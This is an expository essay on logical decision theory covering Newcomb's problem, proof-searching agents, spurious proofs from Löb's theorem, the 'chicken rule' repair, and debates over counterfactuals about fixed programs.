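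A commenter on Salamon's post described a different Omega, who looks only at a dot on the player's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a brain defect that makes people take one box, and a blue dot with a healthy brain and taking both. The commenter thought that every theory should recommend taking both boxes here, because the dot alone determines the prediction. Salamon replied that the answer depends on how Omega came to use dots. If Omega learned the pattern from agents like this one, then had their shared algorithm produced a different output, Omega might have learned a different pattern and put a million in box B for people with blue dots. So two people can agree to alter the computation's output and still disagree about how many boxes to take, because they draw different arrows in the causal model.

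Soares and Fallenstein found two obstacles to making this approach precise. They discuss Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which is closely related to Yudkowsky's and also varies the algorithm's output. The first obstacle is drawing the graph. A detailed description of the world contains transistors or neurons, so something has to identify the algorithms they carry out. An opponent's program may be in another programming language, or its author may have disguised it. No method can succeed in every case, because computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always return the same outputs.

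Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. To give this answer, the graph needs arrows to the opponent's move from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. These arrows are easy to draw when the story specifies them, but nobody has a rule for finding them in a raw description of the world.

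The second obstacle is working out what else changes once the agent has set the node. An opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time changes with it. It is much less clear whether the same is true of an opponent who relies on a rough guess about how the agent thinks, or of an algorithm that merely correlates with the agent's without referring to it. In the beach example, we can learn the effect of sunshine by comparing sunny days with grey ones. We have no such comparisons for a fixed program, because nobody has seen one return different outputs from the same input. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a longer version of the paper, Soares and Fallenstein concluded that no satisfactory graph-based formulation existed yet.

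Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, doubts that the supposition makes sense. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he writes that the theory requires agents to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and also contain a million dollars and "a round square". An agent that avoided this by staying certain of basic arithmetic would have beliefs that break the laws of probability, because arithmetic implies that its supposition is false. Schwarz also asks whether a theory that gave a different answer to this problem would still give the same answers to others. If not, an agent might choose one action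 here because a different action would have good results in another kind of problem.

Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That supposition may be false, but it isn't impossible. The suggestion resembles Salamon's cut at the innards and seems to have the same limit, since changing what kind of agent one copy is has no causal effect on another copy that never examines it. Schwarz wouldn't count this as a loss, because he thinks a selfish agent should defect against its copy. In his view, an engineer who wants agents to cooperate should build them to care about each other.

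Schwarz also has an example in which cutting at the computation seems to change too much. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, so the theory recommends that the man have children. But he already exists, whatever he decides. Cutting at the man's own internal state instead leaves his father's decision unchanged, so he stays childless and is happier. One reader objected that the story becomes inconsistent if every ancestor is certain to have reasoned the same way. Schwarz replied that he had meant the match between father and son to be only likely.

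Soares and Fallenstein instead argued that if we had the missing rules for how an algorithm's output affects every other algorithm, we wouldn't need a graph. In a deterministic setting, the whole environment, including the agent, is a program, so the agent could try to prove what that program returns if the agent takes a given action.

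## Agents that prove what would follow from each action

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev had described an agent of this kind five years before Soares and Fallenstein's paper, in the LessWrong post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). He agreed in the comments that it can be seen as a formalization of Yudkowsky's solution to free will, though he preferred not to discuss free will there.

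His setting contains no uncertainty at all. `agent()` is a program that returns a number standing for an action, and `world()` is a program that calls `agent()` and returns the payoff. Neither takes any input, and the agent has the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes:

```
world():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
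    return box_A + box_B if agent() == 2, otherwise box_B
```

The call in the line that sets `box_B` is Omega's prediction. In the last line, the call is the choice itself.

The agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U". It then returns the A paired with the highest U it found. It can easily prove that world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2. Neither proof depends on how the agent works. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

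### Why the false supposition does no harm

"Implies" has its logical sense here, so an implication with a false premise is true, as in Knecht's sentence about 1 = 2. Since the agent returns 1, "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" is true, but so is "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000". An agent that proved the second implication would return 2 to get the five million dollars.

Suppose the agent did prove it, and found no higher payoff. It would return 2 and the world would pay $1,000, so the proof system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. The same reasoning applies to whichever statement has the highest payoff. The agent makes the first part of that statement true by acting on it, so the world must pay the stated amount. The statements about rejected actions may be only vacuously true, but the agent never acts on them.

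The agent can't discover that its supposition is impossible, either. If it proved that it wouldn't return 2, it could prove in a few more steps that returning 2 yields any payoff at all. It would then return 2, contradicting its own proof. One reader wondered why the agent couldn't use this argument to conclude in advance that it will return 1. It can't because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

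This makes precise the ignorance that Yudkowsky relied on. The agent knows all of its own code, but it can't prove which of its implications are empty, so both actions remain open to it.

### Working out what depends on the choice

A simpler program could replace `agent()` with each number in turn, run `world()`, and keep the best result. Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev had built on, described a case where this fails in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). In his variant of Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction comes from a separate program, `agent2()`, which returns the same number as `agent()` but needn't resemble it otherwise. Replacing only the visible call to `agent()` leaves the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. Cutting a causal model at the action gives the same answer.

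Slepnev's agent does better if it can prove that the two programs return the same number. It then derives payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000 as before, without anyone having specified that Omega's computation depends on the agent's. Nesov concluded that a decision problem shouldn't come with a list of what depends on the agent's choice, because finding this out is part of making the decision.

Proof search therefore replaces the graph that Soares and Fallenstein couldn't construct, but only where suitable proofs exist. If the shortest proof that the two programs agree is longer than the agent's limit, the agent misses the connection. Soares and Fallenstein add that the method has trouble in worlds with chance events, where no action provably leads to one outcome.

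### Five dollars or ten

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show how proof search can go wrong in a problem that looks much easier than Newcomb's. An agent chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It gets $5 if it takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent looks for a proof that taking the five yields x and taking the ten yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

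If this agent searches for long enough, it takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
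3. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is true as well, but emptily, because the agent doesn't take the ten.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The statement "taking the ten yields $0" is true only because the agent never takes the ten. Every step of the proof is valid, so more thought wouldn't correct the mistake.

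The same circular reasoning, through Löb's theorem, can also lead to good outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would lead each to find the proof it needs and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of this result for a similar program that searches only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of that program cooperate if the length is large enough.

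Slepnev's original agent avoids the trap in simple cases because it collects every proof up to its limit before choosing. The ordinary proof that taking the ten yields $10 is short, so the agent finds it along with any spurious ones. The highest payoff on its list is therefore at least $10, and the agent always receives that payoff when it takes the corresponding action.

An agent that acts as soon as it has one proof for each action lacks this protection. If it proves "taking the ten yields $0" before "taking the ten yields $10", it takes the five and never reaches the second proof. Checking short proofs first helps when the world is simple. But Slepnev pointed out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012; UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory) that a long calculation in the branch that pays $10 makes the ordinary proof longer, while the spurious proof can ignore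 that branch and stay about as short as before. His own agent also fails if the ordinary proof exceeds its limit, and nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be.

The trap requires the agent to know a good deal about itself. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that an agent must know the order of its search to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find it first". If the argument worked without this knowledge, it would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

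Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem remains even though real machines are never quite certain what they will do. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning, and so keep going left for a bad reason. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random gives it real experience, but the result of a random action can differ from the result of taking that action habitually. A job applicant who steals once, unpredictably, may learn that stealing is profitable, even though an interviewer who can read the applicant's code would turn away a habitual thief.

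### Taking the action one has ruled out

Slepnev published a repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), using a rule that Nesov had suggested. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. If we ask it about a program that searches for a proof of some statement, it tells us whether the statement has a proof at all, so the agent no longer needs a length limit. The agent then follows three steps:

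1. If the proof system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves it implies.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe. If the proof system is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat, but having the rule in its code changes what the system can prove. Two lemmas show this for Newcomb's problem:

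- **Lemma 1.** The system proves that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000. Both proofs follow from the world program alone.
- **Lemma 2.** The system proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that taking one box implies $42. The two payoffs contradict each other, so it would follow that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, and the system would have proved something false.

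The agent therefore takes one box. In the banknote problem, a spurious proof that taking the ten yields $0 would combine with the ordinary proof to show that the agent doesn't take the ten. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so a sound system can't contain the spurious proof.

Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives a version without an oracle. If the ordinary proofs have length at most L, a spurious proof of similar length would let the system rule out an action with a proof only a little longer than 2L. The agent therefore only has to apply the chicken rule to proofs up to that length, but this requires knowing L beforehand.

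Nesov compares the rule to the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose some method could predict every agent's choice. We could then write a clifftop walker that runs the method on its own code, then steps off if the prediction is "eat" and eats if it is "step off". The method must either predict this walker's choice incorrectly or never give an answer. So no method lets every agent compute its own choice in advance.

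Some agents can still foresee some of their own choices. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes what she calls "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Someone offered the two banknotes knows that they will take the ten, and this doesn't stop them from choosing it. Demski and Garrabrant think people are doing something here that nobody yet understands.

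Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. His version checks the highest conceivable payoff first. Soares and Fallenstein's agent does much the same, going through the outcomes from best to worst and taking the first action that provably leads to one. If the agent had proved it would not take some action, it could prove that the action leads to any outcome, including the best one, so it would find that action at the start of the search.

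Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also wasn't sure whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule, or whether the rule would carry over to agents that reason with probabilities.

### What a proved implication leaves out

The repair makes the agent choose well in these examples, but it doesn't show that "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" describes what *would have* happened. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose a faulty reasoning module makes the agent 99 per cent confident that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both implications are true. Checking only whether the agent's beliefs were true would reveal no error, even though it missed out on 995.

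Requiring proof as well as truth isn't enough either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. Such a proof would let arithmetic prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if the agent takes action 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But almost everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, so the natural verdict is that action 1 would have paid 10. Arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1, so this isn't the fault that the chicken rule fixes.

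The method also fails when an agent applies it to another agent's options, as Slepnev acknowledged in his first post. An agent can rely on the implication that promises the most utility because it then takes that action, but it can't make another agent do the same. Soares and Fallenstein apply their procedure to a program that always returns "Low", when its options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it reports that Med is the program's best option. A bystander who says that the rescuer could have left the child behind is also talking about someone else's options, so Slepnev's method doesn't explain that statement.

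### Alternatives to the impossible supposition

The decision theorist Jessica Taylor has proposed two ways to avoid reasoning about what would happen if a fixed program returned a different output. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent can use implications such as Slepnev's while it is still deciding, but once it knows its choice, the implications about the other actions are vacuously true. Taylor admits that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision, because the two agents know different things. Spurious proofs may also still mislead the agent.

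Taylor also proposes that an agent's source code depends on its whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Suppose a robot reads its own code, takes action X and later asks what would have happened if it had taken Y. She answers that it would have had different code, and so would have read something different beforehand. This involves no contradiction, and it resembles Schwarz's suggestion that the agent should suppose it is a different kind of agent.

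It is hard to decide which other code to imagine. One critic pointed out that if a robot has spent its lifetime learning to take the larger sum, a world where it takes the smaller one might be very strange, perhaps with a prize of 100 for the usually worse option. The robot could then choose badly because it expects a prize that its own world doesn't offer. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine the same optimizing program finding the worse option best.

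Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most people never face the problem of supposing something impossible. "If my decision algorithm recommended one box" can mean "if I had an algorithm that recommended one box", which is false but possible. The supposition is impossible only if it is about one particular mathematical function and the agent stays certain, while making the supposition, that it runs that function. People rarely know exactly which function they run, but a program with access to its source code might.

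For such programs, Kocurek suggests treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The agent considers interpretations on which "this function returns 2" is true and checks what else is true on them. This also answers Schwarz's worry about the laws of probability, because the theorist can keep using "not" and "and" in their ordinary senses while the agent's own "not" and "and" shift in meaning. The proposal makes the original difficulty more manageable but doesn't remove it, because the agent still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek says this depends on the context.

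*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents whose policies may be related to one another. When one of these agents considers an action that it has zero probability of taking, it infers that it would be in a different universe, which is close to Taylor's second proposal. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines what else changes when functional decision theory varies an agent's output. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes too, but when a brain lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, the lesion stays the same. These judgements are plausible, but they depend on a problem description that already specifies what the predictor's model contains and what the lesion affects.

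The logic of self-fulfilling proofs is now much more settled than the theory of counterfactuals. Levine reports that researchers have used the proof assistant Lean to check proofs of cooperation between programs, and the main question he leaves open is how long the proofs in Löb's theorem have to be. For counterpossibles, Kocurek lists accounts based on impossible worlds, on causal models that include mathematical facts, and on shifts of meaning, and he leaves open which is best.
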